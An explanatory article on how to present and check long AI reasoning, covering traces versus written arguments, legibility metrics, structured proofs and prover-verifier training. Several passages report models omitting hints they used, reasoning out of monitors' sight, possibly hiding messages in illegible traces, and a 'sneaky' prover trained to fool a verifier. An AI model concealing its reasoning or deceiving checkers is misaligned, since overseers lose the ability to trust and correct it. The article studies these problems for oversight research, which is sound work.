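# Presenting and checking long AI reasoning so that people can follow it

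## Why long AI reasoning is hard to check

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This reasoning can run to hundreds of steps, sometimes far more. A reader, perhaps a mathematician with a proof or an accountant with a tax calculation, then has to decide whether to believe the conclusion. Both professions have long had ways to check long arguments, but the volume is new, because a model can write more in a few minutes than a careful reader can check in a day.

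### The trace and the written argument

A model that reasons before answering produces two texts, which developers train differently. Its *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working on the problem. Its *written argument* is the case it then makes to a reader for its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written partly by researchers at several large AI companies, explains that reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and reward, in which developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the trace alone. Training therefore shapes the trace only so far as it helps the model reach answers that score well. The trace may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave, and nothing rewards it for being a good explanation.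 Training does push the written argument to look good to whoever judges it, but an argument can look good and still be wrong.

Both texts consist of *steps*. A step is one claim together with the earlier claims it supposedly follows from, so checking a step means checking both the claim and whether it follows. *Legibility* is how easily a given reader can understand a text and judge whether it is correct, so a page of algebra may be legible to a physicist but not to a lawyer.

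*Faithfulness*, which applies only to traces, is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A trace can be legible but leave out the real reason for the answer, and Korbak and colleagues cite several studies that found traces incomplete in this way. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, since a written argument can be sound even if the model reached its conclusion another way.

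### Why models reason in text at all

AI models write out long reasoning mostly because of how they are built. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far up through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A long calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one therefore has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues describe this text, the reasoning trace, as the model's working memory.

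In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text raises that limit by only 20, whereas each extra token of written reasoning gives the model another full pass.

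He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that removing a transformer's reasoning trace reduces its accuracy to what a fixed number of passes can achieve, however developers trained it. In their experiments, open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on competition mathematics when the researchers erased the traces before the final answer. Shuffling individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the traces. Shuffling whole sentences did no harm, probably because a finished trace tends to contain the answer, or most of it, somewhere. If a model can use the sentences equally well in any order, the trace may store information well but be a poor argument for a human reader to follow. He and colleagues also point out that none of their theorems requires a trace to be faithful or even readable.

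People can usually read reasoning traces because models first learn language from human writing and keep many of its habits when they reason. Korbak and colleagues worry that more reinforcement learning could weaken those habits.

The amount that models can do without writing anything is also growing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, then a leading model, could not manage even four steps of simple look-up-and-add without a written reasoning trace, while its reasoning version managed over 100 with one. By September 2026, safety researchers suspected that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). That December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill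 and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

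This is all consistent with the argument from depth, which shows that a given model has a limit but not where it is. The limit will probably keep moving. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a trace as they get better at their basic task of predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help.

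*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports large gains from written reasoning in mathematics, and cites earlier work on 20 datasets that found little or no gain on tasks that don't involve manipulating symbols. So a trace about a legal or historical judgement is likely to be weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than a trace of a long calculation.

### What length does to an argument

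Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the conclusion. The probability that all n steps are right is then p^n. If p is 99%, the chance that a hundred steps are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument is more likely wrong than right.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
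| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the length at which the chance of a flawless argument falls to s. With accuracy p per step, that length is ln(s)/ln(p), so the chance falls to 50% at about 69 steps with 99% accuracy and 693 steps with 99.9%. They conclude that small gains in accuracy per step allow large gains in length. But the same arithmetic makes long arguments hard to check. To be 95% sure that a thousand-step argument is flawless, a checker needs to know that the error rate is no higher than about one step in 19,500, and finding no mistakes in a sample of a few hundred steps is far too little evidence of that.

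Length also makes false alarms more likely. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm when checking a hundred-step argument with no errors.

There is evidence that longer chains fail more often. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on translating tax law into formal rules, found that errors were concentrated in the examples with longer chains of calculation. But the exact figures from p^n are somewhat doubtful, because they depend on two assumptions that don't hold in general. Sinha and colleagues spell them out: each step has the same, independent chance of being right, and the model never corrects itself.

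Models often backtrack as they reason. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes self-correction mid-text as routine. A wrong line in a trace may be harmless because the model withdraws it later, so the number of errors in a trace is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The formula fits a written argument better, because a written argument is meant to be the final version and an error in it usually isn't corrected further down.

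An early error can also carry through to the final answer. *THOR* (2026), a paper on questions that take several look-ups to answer, uses the example of asking which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step picks the wrong author, the later steps can all be true of that person and the answer will still be wrong. A reader who checks those later steps one at a time won't find the error.

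Sinha and colleagues made errors clump on purpose. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers and asked for a running total as the words came in. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Bigger models had the same weakness, but the tested models trained to reason before each answer did not.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives a general form of p^n that does not assume the steps are independent. It multiplies the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right *given that the first was*, and so on down the chain. The product therefore depends only on how accurate the model is before its first error. If a model makes many more errors after a first mistake, an error rate averaged over whole transcripts includes those later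 errors and makes flawless arguments look rarer than they are. But Sinha and colleagues found that smaller models were less accurate by the hundredth turn even when everything before it was correct. In that case, an accuracy rate measured on short arguments is too high for long ones.

Some steps also have no bearing on the conclusion, such as an illustration, an aside, or a second derivation of something already established. If only ten steps out of a hundred matter, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%, compared with 37% if all hundred mattered. Arbuzov and colleagues build a model on this idea, in which a small set of key tokens carries most of the risk, and cite measurements that put the key tokens at 5% to 10% of a text. Their model combines other people's results, and they concede that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one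 benchmark. The percentage does not carry over to steps, since a step is not a token. The idea still applies, and a reader who can find out which steps the conclusion depends on has much less to check.

All of this takes the starting facts for granted, and premises that are themselves only probable need a calculation of their own.

### One problem in three formats

How hard an argument is to check depends a good deal on how it is laid out. A small problem illustrates the main layout choices. A bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. What is its area in square feet? The problem comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used similar problems to test how well students catch errors.

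In ordinary prose, the answer might go like this:

> The bathroom is 10 tiles wide and each tile is 6 inches across, so it is 60 inches wide, which is 5 feet. It is 20 tiles long, so it is 120 inches long, which is 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

When reasoning is written in prose, a reader can compare each sentence with the question and see, for instance, that "six-inch" refers to the side of a tile. But the reader has to work out alone which claims depend on which. This is easy in the tile example but hard when the reasoning runs to two hundred steps and, as Zhou and colleagues put it, often arrives as a "wall of text".

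A *formal proof* is a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. In Lean, the proof language most used by mathematicians, the calculation takes one line:

```lean
example : ((10 : ℚ) * 6 / 12) * (20 * 6 / 12) = 50 := by norm_num
```

The part between the first colon and `:=` is the *formal statement*, the claim to be proved. The symbol ℚ marks the numbers as fractions. The part after `:=` is an instruction to do the arithmetic. If Lean accepts the line, the arithmetic is right and nobody has to redo it.

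The proof checker Lean can verify a formal statement, but not whether that statement correctly represents the original problem. Suppose a model reasons that a six-inch square tile is half a foot wide, so it covers half a square foot, and 200 tiles cover 100 square feet. Lean will accept 200 × 1/2 = 100 because the arithmetic is correct. But a tile half a foot on each side covers a quarter of a square foot, so the model misread the problem before the formal check. Only someone who compares the formal statement with the original question will catch the mistake.

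The remaining format is a *dependency graph*, a diagram whose nodes are claims and whose arrows show which claims rest on which:

```
10 tiles wide ------> width = 5 ft -------+
                          ^               |
                          |               v
tile side = 6 in ---------+        area = 50 sq ft
                          |               ^
                          v               |
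20 tiles long ------> length = 10 ft -----+
```

The three claims on the left come from the question. Each of the other three, together with the arrows leading into it, is a step. The graph shows more clearly than the prose that both dimensions depend on the tile size, while each count of tiles affects only one. A wrong tile size would therefore make both dimensions wrong, whereas a wrong count along the width would not affect the length. The graph doesn't show whether the arithmetic is right, since a node reading "width = 6 ft" would be in the same place with the same arrows. It also omits the premise that a foot is 12 inches, and a reader who assumes the arrows are complete will not look for it.

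Any of these formats works for reasoning with three steps, but with several hundred it helps to work in a set order. The reader first decides whether to read the trace or a written argument, then chooses a format based on which mistakes it will expose, and then checks the reasoning. Finally, the reader plants some known errors and counts how many the check catches, because a check that has never caught an error may be unable to.

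## Deciding whether to read the model's trace or a written argument

A reader who wants to check whether a conclusion is right, such as an engineer checking the load on a bridge, needs a sound argument for it, no matter who wrote the argument or when. Readers need a faithful trace if they want to know how the model reached its conclusion, as when an investigator asks why a model turned down a loan application. Even a flawless justification written afterwards wouldn't help the investigator.

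The same text can help a reader check an answer but mislead them about how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. A reader who redoes the addition will catch the mistake, but nothing in the text shows where it came from. A model can also write that the third side is 16 cm, use 13 cm a few lines later without comment, and get the perimeter right. The written steps then don't support the correct answer, and the model must have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

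Models often seem not to mention hints in their traces. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, asks anyone who uses traces as evidence of how a model reasons to test whether the traces are representative.

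### What each text is good for

Only the raw trace can be direct evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model wrote it while working toward that answer. It is usually a poor choice as an argument because it contains dead ends and withdrawn claims. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display traces, also had trouble telling the phases of a raw trace apart.

A fresh written argument is better than the trace for judging the answer. The reader can ask for more detail, a different order or a formal version, and developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check. But the model already has the answer when it writes the argument. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) produced explanations by giving a model the problem, the trace and the answer, telling it that the answer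 was correct, and asking for the reasoning behind it. An explanation produced this way may be an excellent argument, but it isn't independent evidence of where the answer came from.

Commercial services usually show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the trace or a written argument, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes it, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They found that summaries of Claude's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the hidden traces. One summary covered only the end of a trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and left out all the mathematics.

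A summary is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer is right and of how the model reached it. A gap in the summary may be a gap in the reasoning or something the summarizing model dropped, and the reader can't tell which. The summary can still show roughly which approach the model took. A user who wants to check the answer should ask for a written argument. Finding out how the model got there usually isn't possible from what is displayed.

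### How readable raw traces are

Developers of open models do let people see the raw traces, but some of these are barely readable. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces. Legibility also fell as questions got harder, so a reader who samples traces from easy questions will probably overestimate how legible the traces are.

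The strange passages may help the model reach correct answers. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained, accuracy fell by 53%. That isn't conclusive, because cutting a trace also shortens it, and He and colleagues found that models lose a great deal of accuracy without their traces. Jose leaves open what causes the strange passages, and the candidates include hidden messages, leftover tokens with no function, and accidents of training.

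*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines how training could produce such text. *Language drift* is the movement of a model's language away from ordinary human usage. A mild example, in the style of recent Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(·|x) and π(·|x), averaged over prompts x. Here P is the probability of each possible trace and answer in human language, and π is the model's probability for the same text. The divergence is the average of ln(P/π) over the texts that people would write. It is zero if the model's probabilities match the human ones, and it grows without limit as human-like text becomes less probable under the model.

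They then compare two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example texts, including the reasoning. Because the examples stay fixed, they keep the model's language within some finite distance of human language. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the language of the trace can drift away from human language without lowering the reward, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this drift has no upper limit.

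They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but this doesn't show that making traces readable must reduce accuracy. The model with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on the single most likely answer, while human language spreads some probability over others, and that difference alone makes the drift infinite. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, with the wording of the traces unchanged. Better evidence of a tradeoff comes from DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero, which they cite. A penalty for mixing languages made the traces more readable and the model somewhat worse.

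Their experiments used three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and school arithmetic problems. They trained each model five times by each method, for a total of 30 runs. To measure drift, they cut every trace at intervals of a tenth of its length and had three other models guess the answer from the fragment without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

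Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen already knew how to do the task. Before any training, its first answer was right 41% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma, so it mostly had to learn to stop after answering. If they are right, drift appears when a model has to discover a new way of working, which is also when people most want to read its reasoning. But three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for this, and none of the traces became as garbled as some from leading models.

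The runs also diverged from one another. After reinforcement learning, Llama models that differed only in their training seed had more trouble following each other's traces than their supervised counterparts did. The same was true of Gemma models. A model that differs from another only in its seed is therefore not always good at interpreting the other's trace.

### How researchers score legibility

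Two recent methods measure how legible a trace is. One has an AI model grade the trace, and the other tests whether a weaker model can use it.

In the Google DeepMind study *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) take the grading approach. They start with tasks hard enough that the model probably needs its trace, and keep only the traces that end in a correct answer. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads each trace and gives it two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided, in the language of the question. The coverage score measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to arrive at the answer. Dividing the average score by four gives a percentage.

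The instructions to the grader include worked examples. In each, the question is the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and the model's final answer is 5.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only computes √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
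| Gives the full reasoning, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| Consists of random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the full reasoning, then rejects it for an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks because the trace contains the needed reasoning and a person can read it. Neither score measures whether the trace as a whole is sound, and Emmons and colleagues say that neither measures faithfulness.

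To test the grader, the researchers damaged good traces. Rewriting a trace in a code or a made-up language lowered its legibility score to between 0% and 50%. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often did not change legibility. The researchers then graded five models, which scored from 97% to nearly 100% on legibility and from 95% to 99% on coverage. The lapses in coverage included traces in which Qwen3 235B seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

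DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% on legibility here, which is hard to reconcile with Jose's finding that it often wrote nonsense. Emmons and colleagues left out traces with wrong answers, which they say can be confused, and that may explain part of the gap. Jose also told graders to look for meaningless text, whereas Emmons and colleagues told theirs to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning. But a trace with just a few unintelligible phrases should get 3 out of 4, and an average of 99.2% means that at most about 3% of traces lost even one point, so these differences probably don't fully explain the disagreement. A published legibility score therefore doesn't reliably predict how readable a model's traces will be on someone else's questions.

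Scores also depend on the grader. When Emmons and colleagues switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader, the legibility score of Qwen3 235B fell from 97% to 94%. They advise developers not to train models on these scores, since a model could learn to raise its score without becoming easier to understand.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether much weaker models can use a strong model's trace, rather than asking a grader for an opinion. They take a problem that the strong model has solved and show a weaker model the opening part of the trace. The weaker model continues from there for up to 1,024 tokens and gives an answer. They repeat this with longer openings until the weaker model has seen the whole trace. The strong model's score, called its *transfer utility*, is the weaker models' average accuracy across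 all these lengths. A trace that skips steps will score badly because the weaker model can't fill them in.

They applied this to about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy at 81% but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer were weakly negatively correlated (−0.39). Kimi K2 Thinking was one clear exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for transfer, so a capable model can write traces that weaker readers can use.

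Longer traces tended to transfer better. The ranking of models stayed much the same when the researchers counted only the openings in which the correct answer had not yet appeared, which suggests that the advantage of longer traces does not come simply from stating the answer earlier.

A trace that is easy to continue could still be hard to check. Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model plant a wrong answer in the middle of some traces and carry it through to the end, then asked weak models to judge whether each trace was correct. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms and caught somewhat more errors when the traces came from models with high transfer utility. On the logic puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. On the science questions, the link with transfer utility disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because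 a weak model can't work out a missing chemistry fact from the trace.

The planted errors were also easier to spot than natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed errors fell from 0.83 with planted errors to 0.47 with the model's own errors, which came from harder problems.

Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, so transfer utility is only a stand-in for legibility to people. Still, the test is easy to apply to a long written argument. Someone can give a weaker model the first half and see whether it reaches the conclusion. If it doesn't, that is a reason to look for missing steps.

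### What reading a trace can't settle

Suppose a trace is perfectly readable. A reader who wants to know how the model got its answer will look for the steps that made the difference, and these turn out to be hard to recognize. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by what happens to the model's chance of reaching its answer when it writes that step. They call this the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

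A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question plus the trace so far, and a is the next step. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the target answer and 0 if it doesn't. In most of the analyses, the target is the answer the model originally gave, right or wrong. V(s) is the expected reward if the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once it has also written a. Du and colleagues estimated both by having the model finish the trace 50 times from every step.

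In one geometry trace, the model twice flagged a possible error, in remarks that look much alike. The first was about the setup of the problem, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of a point. The model found a wrong sign there, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, fewer than 2% of steps qualified. They then asked AI judges to find these steps from the text alone, and the best judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong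 answers, about as good as the noise allows, compared with only 8% to 16% in traces with right answers.

Some of that difference may not be real, because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often just the line that states the answer, which is easy to find. The study also used small Qwen3 models, mostly on mathematics, and its readers were AI models. People might do better, though there is no obvious reason to expect it.

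A checker may still need to read a step that has zero advantage. If a model always calculates a particular subtotal correctly when it reaches that point, writing the subtotal doesn't change its chances of success, so the step's advantage is zero. But the conclusion still depends on the subtotal. Advantage helps explain the model's behaviour, but someone judging the answer should check the steps that the argument logically requires.

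By the same measure, fewer traces had a consequential step when the prompt hinted at an answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one step that made a measurable difference to the answer. When a line in the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

Models also often settle on an answer early without being given a hint. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted traces after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. Averaged over four kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

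Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. Not counting brief flips that the model quickly reversed, its answer never changed in 99% of cases where it had to choose a software tool, 67% of multiple-choice questions, and 24% of problems with a numerical answer. A trace is therefore more likely to record how the model found its answer when the answer takes real calculation, which agrees with the argument from depth. Even on harder tests, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed.

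These later passages may still be useful. A forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped, and the text that follows may be a check that found no errors. But when Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B early, they saved about 500 tokens per question and lost less than 2% in accuracy, so such checks can't have mattered often. Larger models show something similar. Panfilov and colleagues found that in 9 of 18 hidden traces on competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it. The problems came from a 2025 contest, so the model may have remembered some of them.

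A derivation written after the decision can still be a good argument, and a reader can check it, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose that answer. Changing something and rerunning the model reveals more about that than close reading does. For example, a reader can remove a suspected hint, or force an answer before the reasoning starts, and see whether the answer changes. These tests require a trace, or at least access to the model. Frontier models now solve some harder problems with no visible reasoning, and for those a written argument is the only text to check.

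## Getting a checkable argument in ordinary prose

A reader who asks a model for a written argument can also choose its layout. Five changes make ordinary prose much easier to check:

1. State the exact conclusion before arguing for it.
2. List the premises, meaning everything the argument takes as given, including definitions and results from elsewhere.
3. Split the argument into numbered steps with one claim each, and make the last step the conclusion itself.
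4. After each step, name the premises and earlier steps that it uses.
5. If a step doesn't obviously follow from those, put the argument for it one level down, as steps 3.1, 3.2 and so on.

A person can rewrite an argument this way by hand or give the list to a model as instructions. In the bathroom problem, a writer who has to name what "width = 5 ft" depends on will list the 10 tiles, the six-inch side and the 12 inches in a foot. The dependency graph left out the last of these premises. The checker also has less to keep in mind, because they can judge each step by looking only at the few lines it cites.

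### Lamport's structured proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed this layout for mathematics. Proofs about algorithms are seldom deep but have many details, and when writing them Lamport kept losing track of what he had already proved. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), he handled this the way programmers do, by arranging the material in levels.

The following proof that √2 is not a fraction has a gap planted in it:

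> Suppose √2 = m/n, where m and n are integers. Squaring gives m² = 2n², so m² is even, and therefore m is even. Write m = 2p. Then 4p² = 2n², so n² = 2p², and n is even too. But m and n cannot both be even, so √2 is not a fraction.

Here is the same proof in a structured form, adapted from Lamport's:

```
THEOREM   No fraction r has r² = 2.
ASSUME    P1. r is a fraction.
          P2. r² = 2.
KNOWN     P3. If the square of an integer is even,
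              the integer is even.
PROVE     A contradiction.
```

1. r = m/n for some integers m and n.      By P1.
2. m is even.
   2.1. m² = 2n².                          By 1 and P2.
   2.2. m is even.                         By 2.1 and P3.
3. n is even.
   3.1. m = 2p for some integer p.         By 2.
   3.2. n² = 2p².                          By 1, P2 and 3.1.
   3.3. n is even.                         By 3.2 and P3.
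4. Contradiction.                          By 2, 3 and ???
```

Nothing in the list rules out m and n both being even, as in 6/4. The proof works only if m/n is in lowest terms, a condition the prose version omits. To repair it, the writer adds to step 1 that m and n have no common factor greater than 1, and then cites step 1 in step 4. Step 1 now needs its own argument, which Lamport puts one level down. He starts with any fraction equal to r, divides the top and bottom by their greatest common divisor, and shows that only 1 divides both results. Readers who already know that every fraction can be written in lowest terms can skip this argument.

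Published proofs have gaps like this too. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) restructures a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook known for its rigour. The theorem is that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak picks two points a < b in the interval and shows that f(b) > f(a). Lamport could not justify the first step, because an interval may contain only one point. The proof also stops at f(b) > f(a), which is not yet the theorem. One extra sentence fixes both problems: by the definition of "increasing", it is enough to assume that a and b are in the interval with a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a). Lamport found another omission by asking why each step held. The proof uses the Mean Value Theorem, which applies only to continuous functions, but doesn't cite the result that supplies continuity, 36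 pages earlier in the book. The theorem is still true, but a student has to fill these gaps alone.

Lamport also lets a step cite only earlier steps at its own level or at the levels above it, and nothing from inside the proof of another step. Step 3.2 above therefore cites step 1 and P2, even though citing 2.1 would have been shorter. A writer may have proved 2.1 under a temporary assumption, for instance that n is positive, which no longer holds in step 3. In prose, it is often hard to tell where such an assumption stops applying.

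In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) recommends adding detail until everything seems obvious and then going one level deeper. Naming the premises also helps when one turns out to be false, because a text search finds every step that cites it.

The evidence that structuring a proof catches errors comes mostly from Lamport's experience. While preparing a class, Lamport found that a half-page proof in a standard topology textbook was wrong. Some twenty years later, Lamport reread the proof and saw nothing wrong with it, but began to restructure it and found the error within minutes. Lamport and a colleague, Martín Abadi, also restructured proofs they had written conventionally for a paper. Almost all of them had serious mistakes, though the theorems were true. In their next project, some of the conjectures themselves were false. But a mathematician who tried the method on the topology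 proof missed the error at first, and found it only while typing up the structured version for Lamport to read.

These are stories from the method's inventor, and none of them compares two groups of checkers. The evidence that published proofs need more checking is somewhat better. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) examines George Bergman's reviews of 84 mathematics papers. Bergman, an algebraist who read papers unusually carefully, reported errors in 28 of them, and in 11 of those a stated result was wrong. Lamport had earlier told audiences that a third of papers contain false theorems, and the article corrects this to false proofs or theorems. The sample covers only one reviewer and mostly one branch of algebra, so the rate for mathematics as a whole could be quite different.

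### Objections to structured proofs

Mathematicians did not take to the idea. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls that many in the first audience objected that it would take the fun out of mathematics. In his note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, he says that an audience twenty years later was calmer but still not ready to try it.

People often complain that structured proofs are long. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof is about 40% longer than the original. Lamport replies that most of the extra length is detail the original left out, and that readers can skip the lower levels. On a screen, software can hide those levels until the reader opens them. Detail added at a lower level doesn't make the main argument harder to follow, as it would in a prose proof.

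Others find structured proofs tedious. One referee complained that Lamport's proofs did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. Another, whom the editor had asked to read the proofs in full, thought the layout might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. The two probably disagreed because they wanted different things from the proofs. Lamport noticed the same split among other readers. People looking for errors liked structured proofs much more than conventional ones, while people who wanted to skim liked them less.

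The most serious objection to structured proofs is that a reader can verify every step and still not see why the theorem is true. Lamport conceded in 1993 that they did not seem ideal for someone who wants only the main ideas. The later answer was to put a *proof sketch*, a few informal sentences on how the argument works, before the steps at any level that needs one. Lamport adds that ordinary prose proofs rarely make clear why a theorem is true either.

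Writing all this out is less of an obstacle when a model does it, and a reader can ask the same model for a sketch. The structure makes missing reasons easy to see, but somebody still has to check the reasons given, because a model can write "By 2 and 3" after a claim that doesn't follow from steps 2 and 3.

### Training a model against a weaker checker

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easy to check. In the best-known attempt, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran a *prover-verifier game* at OpenAI (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). One model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Training the main verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

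The researchers wanted two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it. The researchers prove that a perfect outcome of the game, with no limits on what the prover can learn, has both properties, but real models only approximate that outcome.

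Each round of the game has two phases:

1. **The verifier trains.** It sees right and wrong solutions in equal numbers and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all of them come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from earlier provers, including ones written to deceive.
2. **The prover trains.** An instruction in the prompt tells it to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. A helpful prover should write correct, convincing solutions, and a sneaky prover should write convincing solutions with a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

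For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be the verifier's score for one of them minus the average for the batch. The rewards are then:

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The verifier then starts again from its original state, with those deceptive solutions added to its training data. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to succeed.

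Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They think the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not get harder to fool.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right answer, the father's age, is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 to get 15 for Shawna, then multiplied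 by 5 again to get 75 for her father. All the arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

### What it did for human checkers, and what it cost

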